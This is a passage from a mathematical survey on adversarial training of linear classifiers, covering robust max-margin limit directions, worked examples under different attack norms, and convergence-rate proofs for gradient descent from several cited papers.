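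Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, independently proposed the same construction for $\ell_2$ attacks, calling it the "Robust Max-margin" classifier. Each example has its own radius $c_i$, and the constraint is $z_i\cdot w\ge1+c_i\|w\|_2$. When all the radii equal $c$, they show that the solution is the ordinary max-margin vector multiplied by $1/(1-c/\gamma_2)$, so its direction is still $u_2$. Unequal radii can change the direction. For the signed examples $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the ordinary max-margin direction is $(0,1)$, and both examples are at distance 1 from the boundary. If only $(1,1)$ is attacked, with radius 0.5, the solution tilts by about 14 degrees, which puts that example at distance 1.22 and the other at 0.72. In a simulation with 100 examples in 40 dimensions, 40% of them perturbed, the robust classifier generalised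 better than the ordinary one when the perturbations were large and about equally well when they were small.

For attack norms other than $\ell_2$, the lines have different slopes and can cross. The curve $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ is the maximum of these lines at each $c$, so it is convex. As $c$ grows, only a flatter line can overtake the highest one, and that line has a smaller value at $c = 0$ and reaches zero at a larger $c$. A larger training radius therefore never lowers the $\ell_q$ margin of the limit and never raises its $\ell_2$ margin.

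The limit also withstands more than the attack it trained against. The height of its line at $c$ is $\gamma_{2,q}(c)>0$, so the line has not yet reached zero, and

$$\ell_q\text{ margin of }u_{2,q}(c)\ =\ c+\frac{\gamma_{2,q}(c)}{\|u_{2,q}(c)\|_p}\ >\ c.$$

Li and colleagues give the weaker statement that the margin is at least $c$. Since no margin can exceed $\gamma_q$, the margin of the limit must approach $\gamma_q$ as $c$ does. If $u_q$ is unique, the direction approaches $u_q$. If several directions tie for $u_q$, their lines all reach zero at $\gamma_q$, and the one that starts highest stays highest until then, so the direction approaches the tied candidate with the largest $\ell_2$ margin.

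So the summary generally describes the endpoint of a path that starts at $u_2$. The directions in between need not be combinations of the two endpoints. For $z=(3,2,1)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 1, $u_2$ points along $(3,2,1)$ and $u_\infty=(1,0,0)$, but the limit points along $(2,1,0)$, which is not a combination of them. This is possible because the theory mixes the norms, and the best direction for a mixed norm can lie outside the plane spanned by $u_2$ and $u_\infty$.

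Li and colleagues write that adversarial training changes the implicit bias "no matter how small the perturbation is". Their own linear experiment is an exception, even for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On its four points, listed in the previous section, the direction $(0,1)$ is both $u_2$ and $u_\infty$. Its line starts highest and ends last, so it is highest at every radius. The run with an $\ell_\infty$ attack did approach $(0,1)$, as the theorem predicts, but it would also have done so if the dual-norm summary were correct or if adversarial training did not change the direction at all.

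Such coincidences are common in low dimensions. If $u_2$ and $u_q$ share $d$ linearly independent support vectors, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, then they are the same direction, because both must give these $d$ examples equal scores and only one direction does so.

The $\ell_2$ part of the mixture comes from the optimiser. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) considers steepest descent on the robust loss in other norms. When the steps use the $\ell_p$ norm, the solution of the corresponding margin problem is $u_q$ at every radius below $\gamma_q$.

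### One example under an $\ell_\infty$ attack

In their appendix, Li and colleagues disprove the dual-norm summary with the inputs $(10,1)$, labelled $+1$, and $(-10,-1)$, labelled $-1$. Multiplying either input by its label gives $z=(10,1)$, so $u_2$ points along $(10,1)$, while $u_\infty=(1,0)$, with $\gamma_\infty=10$.

For a single example, the thickened hull is just the box of points within $c$ of $z$ in every coordinate. Its nearest point to the origin has each coordinate moved towards zero by $c$, stopping at zero if it gets there. The limit is thus along the vector with coordinates

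$$\operatorname{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j|-c,\,0).$$

This operation is soft thresholding, which also appears in the Lasso. Feng and Paudice prove the formula directly from a chain of inequalities. For any $w$,

$$z\cdot w-c\|w\|_1\ \le\ \sum_j(|z_j|-c)\,|w_j|\ \le\ \sum_j\max(|z_j|-c,0)\,|w_j|\ \le\ \Big(\sum_j\max(|z_j|-c,0)^2\Big)^{1/2}\|w\|_2.$$

The first inequality is an equality when every nonzero weight has the same sign as its coordinate. Equality in the second requires zero weight on coordinates smaller than $c$, and equality in the third, Cauchy–Schwarz, requires the weights to be proportional to what remains after the subtraction. The thresholded vector meets all three conditions, and its length is $\gamma_{2,\infty}(c)$.

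| Radius $c$ | Limit direction | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin | $\gamma_{2,\infty}(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(10,1)$ | 10.05 | 9.18 | 10.05 |
| 0.5 | $(19,1)$ | 10.04 | 9.55 | 9.51 |
| 1 | $(1,0)$ | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |

At $c=0.5$ the limit is neither $u_2$ nor $u_\infty$, as adding up the updates shows. The weights start at zero, and the first step uses the clean example, so it adds a multiple of $(10,1)$. Both weights are now positive, so every later step adds a multiple of $z-(0.5,0.5)=(9.5,0.5)$. The weights grow without bound, so the first step becomes negligible and the direction tends to $(9.5,0.5)$, or $(19,1)$ after rescaling.

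The limit is exactly $u_\infty$ for every permitted $c \ge 1$, and the threshold $\gamma_\infty$ is 10, so the dual-norm summary holds on this dataset for nine tenths of the permitted radii. More generally, for a single example with one largest coordinate, the $\ell_\infty$ limit equals $u_\infty$ when $c$ is at least the absolute value of the second-largest coordinate.

Training against an $\ell_1$ attack on the same example evens out large weights, whereas $\ell_\infty$ training removes small ones. The perturbation set is now a diamond instead of a box, and its nearest point to the origin is found by using the whole perturbation to shrink the largest coordinate until it equals the next largest. The limit direction is therefore $(10-c,1)$ up to $c=9$, where it reaches $u_1$, the direction of $(1,1)$. It stays there until $c$ reaches $\gamma_1=11$. At $c=4.5$, the direction is $(11,2)$, and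 its $\ell_1$ margin is 10.18, compared with 10.10 for $u_2$ and 11 for $u_1$.

For attack norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, other than $\ell_2$, the limit for a single example $z$ is not $u_q$ for any $c<\gamma_q$, unless $u_q$ and $u_2$ coincide. Suppose the limit were $u_q$ at some $c<\gamma_q$. The worst perturbation against $u_q$ shifts $z$ straight towards the origin, because this is the shortest route in the $\ell_q$ norm to a point with score zero. The shifted example is therefore still parallel to $z$. It is also the nearest point that defines the limit, so the limit would be parallel to $z$ too. That direction is $u_2$, so $u_q$ and $u_2$ would have to coincide.

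### Many small coordinates

In two dimensions the stakes were low, since standard training already achieved an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 9.18 out of a possible 10. The gap can be far larger when many weak coordinates accompany a strong one. Feng and Paudice use a single example of the form

$$x=\Big(2,\ \tfrac1m,\ \dots,\ \tfrac1m\Big)$$

with label $+1$ and $m^2$ small coordinates. Its squared length is $4+m^2\cdot\frac1{m^2}=5$, and its $\ell_1$ norm is $2+m$. Standard training converges to the direction of $x$ itself, so

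$$\ell_\infty\text{ margin of }u_2=\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_1}=\frac{5}{2+m},$$

which tends to zero as $m$ grows. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 2 whatever $m$ is.

For $m=100$ there are 10,000 small coordinates of size 0.01, and the $\ell_\infty$ margin of $u_2$ is about 0.049. An attacker can therefore change the prediction by shifting every coordinate by 0.05, which is only 2.5% of the first coordinate. With weights equal to $x$, the small coordinates contribute 1 of the 5 points of the clean score but 100 of the 102 units of the weights' $\ell_1$ norm, and an attack of size $c$ lowers the score by $c$ for every unit of that norm. Setting their weights to zero lowers the Euclidean margin only from 2.24 to 2 and raises the $\ell_\infty$ margin by a factor of about 41.

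The soft-thresholding formula gives the limit of adversarial training at each radius:

| Radius $c$ | First weight divided by each small weight | $\ell_\infty$ margin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.049 |
| 0.005 | 399 | 0.086 |
| 0.009 | 1,991 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 or more, below 2 | small weights are zero | 2 |

Most of the improvement comes between $c=0.009$ and $c=0.01$. Even at $c=0.009$, the small weights make up more than four fifths of the $\ell_1$ length because there are so many of them. The training radius is also a poor guide to how robust the resulting classifier is. On this example, standard training already produces a classifier that withstands attacks of size 0.01, with a margin almost five times that size. Adversarial training at radius 0.01 converges to a classifier that withstands attacks 200 times as large as that radius.

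These are the margins in the limit, and a finite training run may fall well short of them. Feng and Paudice chose this kind of data, with $m$ growing with the training time, because gradient descent reduces the robust loss on it very slowly.

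## Why gradient descent reaches that classifier

For a fixed attack norm and a radius $c$ below $\gamma_q$, let $u$ be the robust max-margin direction $u_{2,q}(c)$ and let $\gamma$ be $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$. Li et al. and Feng and Paudice prove, under different conditions, that $w(t)/\|w(t)\|_2$ converges to $u$. Both proofs start from the same inequality about a single update.

### Every update has a component along the limit

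With the exponential loss, one step of adversarial training moves the weights by $\eta$ times

$$-\nabla L_c(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-s_i}\big(z_i-c\,v(w)\big),\qquad s_i=z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p.$$

Take the inner product with $u$. The vector $v(w)$ has $\ell_q$ size one, so $v(w)\cdot u\le\|u\|_p$, and therefore

$$\big(z_i-c\,v(w)\big)\cdot u\ \ge\ z_i\cdot u-c\|u\|_p\ \ge\ \gamma$$

for every example. Averaging with the weights $e^{-s_i}$ gives

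$$-\nabla L_c(w)\cdot u\ \ge\ \gamma\,L_c(w).$$

The shift that most increases the loss at the current weights $w$ is one of those under which $u$ still classifies the example correctly. A gradient step on the attacked examples therefore increases the component of $w$ along $u$, whatever $w$ is. The inequality also holds for the first step from $w=0$, where training uses the clean examples.

The same argument holds for any unit vector that withstands the attack, with that vector's smallest attacked score in place of $\gamma$, so it doesn't single out $u$. The last step of the proof depends on $u$ having the largest such score.

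### The weights leave the origin and the loss falls

The component of $w(t)$ along $u$ can only grow. If the first step has size $\eta_0$, then $w(t)\cdot u\ge\eta_0\gamma$ from then on, so the length of $w(t)$ is at least $\eta_0\gamma$. The same bound holds on the line segments between these iterates. Training therefore avoids the kink at the origin and the region around it where the curvature grows without bound.

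For attack norms with $1<q\le2$, the curvature of $L_c$ outside that region is at most $m\,L_c(w)$, where $m$ doesn't depend on $t$. The reason is that $L_c$ is an average of exponentials, and differentiating an exponential twice returns the exponential times bounded factors. The curvature thus shrinks along with the loss, and a constant step that is small enough after the first update remains small enough for the rest of the run. Such a step satisfies

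$$L_c(w(t+1))\ \le\ L_c(w(t))-\frac\eta2\,\|\nabla L_c(w(t))\|_2^2.$$

Li and colleagues turn this into a rate by comparing $w(t)$ with the reference vector $(\log t/\gamma)\,u$. Every attacked score of the reference is at least $\log t$, so its robust loss is at most $1/t$, and its squared length is $\log^2t/\gamma^2$. For a convex function, gradient descent with such steps gets within about (squared distance to the reference)$/(\eta t)$ of the reference's loss after $t$ steps. This gives their Theorem 3.3:

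$$L_c(w(t))=O\!\left(\frac{\log^2t}{t\,\eta\,\gamma^2}\right).$$

The factor $\log^2t$ is avoidable. The inequality of the previous subsection implies $\|\nabla L_c\|_2\ge\gamma L_c$. Substituting this into the descent inequality shows that $1/L_c$ grows by at least $\eta\gamma^2/2$ at every step, so

$$L_c(w(t))\le\frac{2}{\eta\gamma^2(t-1)}.$$

It is the discrete version of the argument that Bao gives for standard training.

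### The norm diverges along a nearly straight path

Let $F(w)=\min_iz_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p$ again be the smallest attacked score. Since $F(w)\le\gamma\|w\|_2$, some example always contributes at least $e^{-\gamma\|w\|_2}$ to the sum of the losses. Hence

$$\|w(t)\|_2\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\log\frac{1}{n\,L_c(w(t))},$$

and the right-hand side grows like $\log t/\gamma$. As in standard training, steps of order $1/t$ also keep the norm from growing faster than order $\log t$.

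For the direction, compare how much the logarithm of the loss falls with how far the weights travel. Keeping the second-order term in the descent inequality and dividing by $L_c$ gives, for each step,

$$\log L_c(w(t+1))\ \le\ \log L_c(w(t))-\gamma\,\big(\eta\|\nabla L_c(w(t))\|_2\big)+\frac{m\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla L_c(w(t))\|_2^2.$$

The bracket is the length of the step. The last terms add up to a finite number over the whole run, because the descent inequality caps the sum of $\frac\eta2\|\nabla L_c\|_2^2$ at the loss after the first step. So, up to a constant, $\log L_c$ falls by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance travelled. The distance travelled is at least the distance from the starting point, and the smallest attacked score is at least $-\log(nL_c)$, which leaves

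$$F(w(t))\ \ge\ \gamma\|w(t)\|_2-C.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the data and the first step, but not on $t$. No weight vector of length $\|w(t)\|_2$ has a smallest attacked score above $\gamma\|w(t)\|_2$, so the smallest attacked score of $w(t)$ stays within a fixed amount of the optimum as both go to infinity. However long gradient descent runs, its path is longer than the straight line from the origin to $w(t)$ by at most a constant.

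Li and colleagues deduce convergence from this inequality and the uniqueness of $u$, and then state the rate without spelling out the last step. The thickened hull of the previous section supplies it. The vector $\gamma u$ is a point of that hull, so $\gamma u=\sum_i\pi_iz_i+e$ with non-negative weights $\pi_i$ that sum to one and $\|e\|_q\le c$. Taking the inner product with $w$ gives

$$F(w)\ \le\ \sum_i\pi_i\,z_i\cdot w+e\cdot w\ =\ \gamma\,u\cdot w\qquad\text{for every } w.$$

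Combining the two bounds on $F(w(t))$,

$$1-\frac{u\cdot w(t)}{\|w(t)\|_2}\ \le\ \frac{C}{\gamma\|w(t)\|_2}.$$

The right-hand side is of order $1/\log t$, so the cosine of the angle between $w(t)$ and $u$ tends to one.

Now split the weights as $w(t)=a(t)\,u+r(t)$, with $r(t)$ perpendicular to $u$. Then

$$\|r(t)\|_2^2=\big(\|w(t)\|_2-a(t)\big)\big(\|w(t)\|_2+a(t)\big)\ \le\ \frac{2C}{\gamma}\,\|w(t)\|_2.$$

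The component $a(t)$ along $u$ grows like $\log t$, and the perpendicular component $r(t)$ grows at most like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so $r(t)$ becomes negligible next to $a(t)$. This argument doesn't rule out that $r(t)$ goes to infinity.

### How the optimality conditions emerge from the updates

There is a second way to see why the limit is $u$, which explains what the attacked examples contribute. The solution of the robust support vector machine is $\hat w=u/\gamma$. Because that problem is convex, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for constrained optimisation, identify its solution:

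$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,(z_i-c\,v^*),\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\qquad \alpha_i=0\ \text{ unless }\ z_i\cdot\hat w-c\|\hat w\|_p=1,$$

where $v^*$ is a subgradient of the $\ell_p$ norm at $\hat w$.

Each of these conditions corresponds to a property of the updates. Training starts at zero, so $w(t)$ is the sum of all past steps, and every step adds non-negative multiples of the vectors $z_i-c\,v(w)$. The shift $v(w)$ depends only on the direction of $w$, so it converges when the direction does, provided the $\ell_p$ norm is differentiable at the limiting direction. The examples with the smallest attacked score dominate the late updates, just as those with the smallest score do in standard training, so only their contributions remain in the limit of $w(t)/\log t$.

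Li and colleagues offer this as intuition, since it presupposes that the direction converges. (They also rescale a vector $\theta$ whose smallest clean score is 1 by the factor $1+c\|\theta\|_p$ to meet the robust constraints. The correct factor is $1/(1-c\|\theta\|_p)$.)

With an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the shift need not settle. Take again $z=(2,0.1)$ with $c=1$, where $\hat w=(1,0)$ and the second weight keeps crossing zero. The KKT conditions hold with $v^*=(1,0.1)$, because $z-c\,v^*=(1,0)$. The second entry of $v^*$, 0.1, is an average of the signs that the second weight takes during training. The downward push is 0.9 when this weight is positive, and the upward push is 1.1 when it is negative. The pushes cancel if the positive sign accounts for 55% of the total step size, which makes the average sign $0.55-0.45=0.1$.

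### What the first theorem requires

Theorem 3.4 of Li and colleagues states that

$$1-\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|_2}\cdot u_{2,q}(c)=O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\log t}\right).$$

The left-hand side is half the squared directional error, so the directional error is of order $\sqrt{\log n/\log t}$, or $1/\sqrt{\log t}$ for a fixed dataset. The theorem has the following conditions:

- The loss is exponential, every input has $\ell_2$ length at most 1, and $c<\gamma_q$.
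- Training starts at $w=0$ and takes a first step of size 1 on the clean examples.
- Every later step has the same size $\eta\le\min\{1/M_p,\,1\}$, where

$$M_p=\left[(1+c\sqrt d)^2+\frac{c(p-1)}{\gamma}\,d^{\frac{3p-2}{2p-2}}\right]e^{-\gamma^2+c\sqrt d}.$$

- The attack norm lies strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$.

The permitted step size $\eta$ shrinks exponentially with $\sqrt d$. For 10,000 input coordinates and $c=0.1$, the first term of $M_p$ alone limits $\eta$ to about one millionth. The exponential comes from the first step. After a step of size 1, the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights can be as large as $\sqrt d$, so the attacked loss can reach $e^{1+c\sqrt d}$, and the proof has to allow for the curvature at that loss.

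For $q\le2$, the argument allows a larger step size. In this case $\|w\|_p\le\|w\|_2$, so the attack lowers a score by at most $c\|w\|_2$ and the exponential factor does not depend on $d$. The curvature of the $\ell_p$ norm is at most $(p-1)\sqrt d/\|w\|_2$, so the step size has to shrink only polynomially with the dimension.

The published proof has a gap for $2<q<\infty$. It bounds the terms $|w_j|^{p-2}$ in the curvature by their value at the largest weight, but for $p<2$ these terms grow without limit as a weight approaches zero. The conclusion still holds for the logistic loss, because the first stage of the argument in the next subsection doesn't require a curvature bound and applies to every attack norm.

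At the two ends of the range, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, the constant $M_p$ is infinite, so Li and colleagues use approximations. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they replace each $|w_j|$ in the penalty $c\|w\|_1$ with $\sqrt{w_j^2+\lambda}$, which is differentiable everywhere. The limit direction of the smoothed problem tends to $u_{2,\infty}(c)$ as $\lambda$ tends to zero. However, their step size, $1/(1+2c/\sqrt\lambda)^2$, also tends to zero, so the result covers the smoothed loss for each $\lambda>0$ but not the $\ell_\infty$ attack itself.

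Their experiment used far larger steps than the theory allows. They ran an $\ell_\infty$ attack and an $\ell_q$ attack with $q=1000$ on the four-point dataset, using steps of 0.1 for 500,000 iterations, and the two runs behaved similarly. For $q=1000$, the exponent of $d$ in $M_p$ is 501, so even with two input coordinates the formula would require a step of about $10^{-148}$.

### Any constant step size under $\ell_\infty$ attacks

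Feng and Paudice remove both the restriction on the step and the smoothing. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the logistic loss, $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $c<\gamma_\infty$, and any fixed $\eta>0$. They sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so their $\eta$ corresponds to $\eta/n$ in the earlier formulas. This subsection and the next follow their convention. For training from $w(0)=0$, with $a(t)$ and $r(t)$ as above, they prove for $t\ge3$ that

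$$a(t)\ge\frac1\gamma\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\eta\gamma^2}{2}t\Big),\qquad \|r(t)\|_2\le C_r\log\log t,$$

$$\left\|\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|_2}-u_{2,\infty}(c)\right\|_2\le\frac{2\|r(t)\|_2}{a(t)}=O\!\left(\frac{\log\log t}{\log t}\right).$$

The constant $C_r$ depends on the dataset and the step size but not on $t$, and the starting point can be any fixed vector.

The lower bound on $a(t)$ follows from the single-update inequality. In the logistic loss, example $i$ has weight $\lambda_i=1/(1+e^{s_i})$, so one step raises $a$ by at least $\eta\gamma\sum_i\lambda_i$. Because $F(w)\le\gamma\,u\cdot w$, some example has an attacked score of at most $\gamma a(t)$, and its weight is therefore at least $\frac12e^{-\gamma a(t)}$. So $e^{\gamma a(t)}$ grows by at least $\eta\gamma^2/2$ per step.

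With large steps the loss can go up as well as down, so the descent inequality is no longer available. Feng and Paudice instead measure the distance from $w(t)$ to a comparison point $\tilde w$ of their choosing. Convexity alone gives

$$\|w(t+1)-\tilde w\|_2^2\ \le\ \|w(t)-\tilde w\|_2^2+2\eta\big(L_c(\tilde w)-L_c(w(t))\big)+\|w(t+1)-w(t)\|_2^2.$$

The weights $w(t)$ can move away from $\tilde w$ only while $\tilde w$ has a higher loss than $w(t)$, or when a single long step overshoots. If both effects are small in total, $w(t)$ stays near $\tilde w$, whose position is known.

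In the first stage, the comparison point moves out along $u$, and its distance from the origin at time $t$ is $\frac1\gamma\log(1+\frac{\eta\gamma^2}{2}t)$. Each move brings it closer to $w(t)$, because $w(t)$ is always at least as far along $u$. The comparison point's loss at time $t$ is of order $1/t$, so the sum of its losses up to time $t$ is of order $\log t$.

The squared steps also have a manageable total. The logistic loss has slope at most 1, so no step is longer than a fixed bound, and each squared step is at most a constant times the progress that the step makes along $u$. Their sum is at most a constant times $a(t)$. Putting the pieces together,

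$$\|w(t)-\tilde w(t)\|_2^2\ \le\ O(\log t)+K\,a(t)\ \le\ O(\log t)+K\,\|w(t)-\tilde w(t)\|_2,$$

where $K$ is a constant. This forces the distance to be of order $\sqrt{\log t}$. The perpendicular component $r(t)$ is no longer than that, which recovers the directional error of $1/\sqrt{\log t}$, now for every constant step. The first stage has a useful by-product. The loss is now at most of order $t^{-3/4}$, so the squared steps are of order $t^{-3/2}$ and their sum over the whole run is finite.

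The second stage needs a better comparison point, since $w(t)$ doesn't in fact stay close to the line through $u$. Far out along $u$, adding a perpendicular vector $r$ changes the robust loss by a factor that depends on $r$ alone:

$$L_c(a\,u+r)\ \approx\ e^{-\gamma a}\,G(r),\qquad G(r)=\sum_{i}e^{-p_i(r)}.$$

Here the sum runs over the examples with the smallest attacked score under $u$, and $p_i(r)$ is the change that $r$ makes to the attacked score of example $i$. Gradient descent moves $r(t)$ towards points where $G$ is small, so $G$ should be small at the comparison point too.

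Bounding $r(T)$ is difficult because $G$ may have no minimiser, in which case its infimum lies at infinity. Feng and Paudice show that a vector whose length is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gets within $\varepsilon$ of the infimum. They take $\varepsilon=1/\log T$, so the comparison vector's length is only of order $\log\log T$. The excess loss at time $t$ is then at most of order $\frac{1}{t\log T}$, and its sum up to time $T$ is bounded. The squared steps also have a finite sum, so $r(T)$ is not much further from the comparison vector than $r$ was when the comparison began.

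The second stage begins at time $e^{(\log\log T)^2}$, or about step 60,000 for $T=10^{12}$. By then, the examples with larger attacked scores have little effect, and the first stage's bound, $\sqrt{\log t}$, equals $\log\log T$. Every contribution to $\|r(T)\|_2$ is therefore of order $\log\log T$ or less.

When $G$ has a minimiser, the same argument works with a single fixed comparison vector and no excess loss. The perpendicular component then stays bounded, and the directional error is of order $1/\log t$, as for standard training on almost every dataset. An earlier analysis of standard training with large steps, by Wu, Braverman and Lee, assumed rank conditions on the dataset to bound the perpendicular component. Using the moving comparison points avoids such conditions.

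### Two examples that attain the slower rate

Is the factor $\log\log t$ real, or does the proof merely fail to remove it? In Proposition 3.2, Feng and Paudice settle this with two signed examples and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $c=\frac14$:

$$z_1=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac14\big),\qquad z_2=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\big).$$

Here $\gamma_\infty=\frac12$, so the data remain separable under attack, with $u_{2,\infty}(c)=(1,0)$ and $\gamma=\frac14$. The first step uses the clean examples and leads to $w(1)=(\frac\eta2,\frac{3\eta}8)$. Both weights are positive, so the attack subtracts $\frac14$ from every coordinate, and the examples become

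$$\big(\tfrac14,0\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(\tfrac14,\tfrac14\big).$$

Neither has a negative coordinate, so both weights stay positive and the attack never changes again. The attacked scores are $w_1/4$ and $(w_1+w_2)/4$. For large $t$ the updates are approximately

$$w_1(t+1)-w_1(t)\approx\frac\eta4\,e^{-w_1/4}\big(1+e^{-w_2/4}\big),\qquad w_2(t+1)-w_2(t)\approx\frac\eta4\,e^{-w_1/4}e^{-w_2/4}.$$

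The first makes $e^{w_1/4}$ grow in proportion to $t$, so $w_1$ is $4\log t$ plus a bounded term. The second then makes $e^{w_2/4}$ grow by an amount of order $1/t$ at each step. It therefore grows like $\log t$, and $w_2$ is $4\log\log t$ plus a bounded term. Since the limit direction is $(1,0)$, the directional error is approximately $w_2/w_1$, and

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\log t}{\log\log t}\left\|\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|_2}-(1,0)\right\|_2=1$$

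for every constant step size. No better rate can hold for all datasets.

The second weight keeps growing because $z_2$ always pushes it up, though ever more weakly, and nothing pushes it down, since the attack exactly cancels the second coordinate of $z_1$. At a perpendicular vector $(0,\rho)$ with $\rho>0$, the function $G$ equals $1+e^{-\rho/4}$, which decreases towards its infimum of 1 as $\rho$ grows but never reaches it. Getting within $1/\log T$ of the infimum takes $\rho=4\log\log T$, which is also the size the second weight reaches.

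This is the adversarial counterpart of the degenerate datasets in standard training. Both examples have the smallest attacked score, but the KKT coefficients are $\alpha_1=16$ and $\alpha_2=0$. Changing the second coordinate of $z_1$ from 0.25 to 0.24 removes the degeneracy, because the attacked example becomes $(0.25,-0.01)$ and pushes the second weight down slightly. That weight then settles at about 12.4, where the two pushes balance, and the error eventually falls like $3.1/\log t$. But $4\log\log t$ doesn't reach 12.4 until $t$ is about $4\times10^9$, so in an ordinary run the two datasets would look much the same.

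At a fixed radius, both proven rates are logarithmic. With all constants set to 1, they compare as follows with the usual rate of standard training:

| Steps $t$ | $1/\sqrt{\log t}$ (Li and colleagues) | $\log\log t/\log t$ (Feng and Paudice) | $1/\log t$ (standard training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| $10^6$ | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.072 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.018 |

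Reaching an error of 0.1 would take about $10^{43}$ steps at the first rate and $3\times10^{15}$ at the second. The actual constants depend on the data, the radius and the step size, and they can matter more than the difference between the columns. Li and colleagues obtain a polynomial rate for $\ell_2$ attacks, but only by choosing a radius closer to $\gamma_2$ for longer planned runs.

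## Speed with a constant step size: adversarial against standard training

With an $\ell_2$ attack, adversarial and standard training converge to the same direction, $u_2$, so adversarial training can only have an advantage in speed. Two groups claimed in 2019 that this advantage is exponential, but they measured different things. Charles and colleagues count the steps until the $\ell_2$ margin reaches the attack radius $c$. Li and colleagues measure how close the direction is to $u_2$ after $T$ steps. The claim by Charles and colleagues holds at any fixed radius below $\gamma_2$, but the one by Li and colleagues holds only if the radius is chosen according to $T$. At a fixed radius, the directional error still shrinks only logarithmically.

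All attacks in this section are $\ell_2$ attacks, and the theorems assume inputs of length at most 1, so that $\gamma_2\le1$.

### Reaching a margin equal to the attack radius

The shortest proof concerns the Perceptron, a classical algorithm that changes the weights only when it meets a misclassified example. In the adversarial version of Charles and colleagues, the weights start at zero. The algorithm draws a random example and updates only if the attacked score $z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_2$ is zero or negative:

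$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+z_i-c\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2},$$

with no shift when $w=0$. Each update raises the component of $w$ along $u_2$ by at least $\gamma_2-c$, as in the previous section. The length grows more slowly, because

$$\Big\|w+z_i-c\,\tfrac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big\|_2^2=\|w\|_2^2+2\big(z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_2\big)+\Big\|z_i-c\,\tfrac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big\|_2^2\ \le\ \|w\|_2^2+(1+c)^2.$$

The middle term is never positive, since the algorithm updates only in that case. After $N$ updates,

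$$N(\gamma_2-c)\ \le\ w\cdot u_2\ \le\ \|w\|_2\ \le\ (1+c)\sqrt N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le\left(\frac{1+c}{\gamma_2-c}\right)^2.$$

Once the updates stop, every attacked score is positive and the margin exceeds $c$.

The ordinary Perceptron is the case $c=0$. It stops at the first separator it finds, however small the margin. For $\gamma_2=0.1$, it takes at most 100 updates to separate the data. The adversarial version takes at most 441 to reach half the best margin and at most 11,881 to reach 90% of it. A bad starting point $w(0)$ has little effect, since by the same two estimates it adds at most $4\|w(0)\|_2/(\gamma_2-c)$ to the bound.

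For gradient descent on the logistic loss, Theorem 5 of Charles and colleagues starts at zero, takes a first step of size 1 on the clean examples, and then uses steps of at most

$$\left(\frac{2c}{\gamma_2-c}+(1+c)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

With a constant $\eta$ from then on, it gives

$$L_c(w(t))\ \le\ \frac1t+\frac{1}{\eta(t-1)}\left(\frac14+\frac{\log^2t}{(\gamma_2-c)^2}\right).$$

General theory for convex functions with kinks promises only $1/\sqrt t$, but here the weights stay away from the only kink. Corollary 1 combines Theorem 5 with the loss threshold $(\log2)/n$ from the section on the attack radius. For every exponent $k>1$, the margin is at least $c$ whenever

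$$t\ \ge\ \max\left\{C_k,\ \left(\frac{n}{\eta(\gamma_2-c)^2\log2}\right)^k\right\}.$$

The constant $C_k$ absorbs the factor $\log^2t$, and it grows very quickly as $k$ approaches 1. By the definition in the proof, it is about 5,900 for $k=2$ and about $10^{44}$ for $k=1.1$. Neither $k$ nor $C_k$ is needed, because for the exponential loss, the bound $L_c(w(t))\le2/(\eta(\gamma_2-c)^2(t-1))$ from the previous section shows that $1+2n/(\eta(\gamma_2-c)^2)$ steps are enough.

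Charles and colleagues summarise their result as order $(\gamma_2-c)^{-2k}$ steps. This leaves out the step size, whose upper limit also shrinks in proportion to $\gamma_2-c$ when the gap is small, so the corollary as stated gives $(\gamma_2-c)^{-3k}$. Their proof uses a lower bound of $(\gamma_2-c)/2$ on the length of the weights, but the first step uses clean examples, which ensures a length of at least $\gamma_2/2$. With that bound, the step-size limit becomes $1/(2c/\gamma_2+(1+c)^2)$, which is always above $1/6$, and the order $(\gamma_2-c)^{-2k}$ is correct.

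A stochastic version uses one random example per step. The average of all the weight vectors so far is guaranteed, with high probability, to reach margin $c$ after on the order of $\big(n/(\eta(\gamma_2-c)^3)\big)^k$ steps. The step size can stay fixed as $c$ approaches $\gamma_2$, and the bound depends on the probability of failure only through its logarithm.

### How long standard training can take

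For the other half of the comparison, Charles and colleagues train on a single signed example, $z=(1,0)$, from the starting point $(0,h)$. Each step has size 1. As in the first section's one-point example, only the first weight changes. Its value $a_t$ follows

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\frac{1}{1+e^{a_t}},\qquad a_0=0,$$

which implies $a_t\le\log(t+1)$ by induction. The margin is $a_t/\sqrt{a_t^2+h^2}$. It reaches $c$ only when $a_t\ge ch/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and therefore only when

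$$t+1\ \ge\ \exp\!\left(\frac{ch}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right).$$

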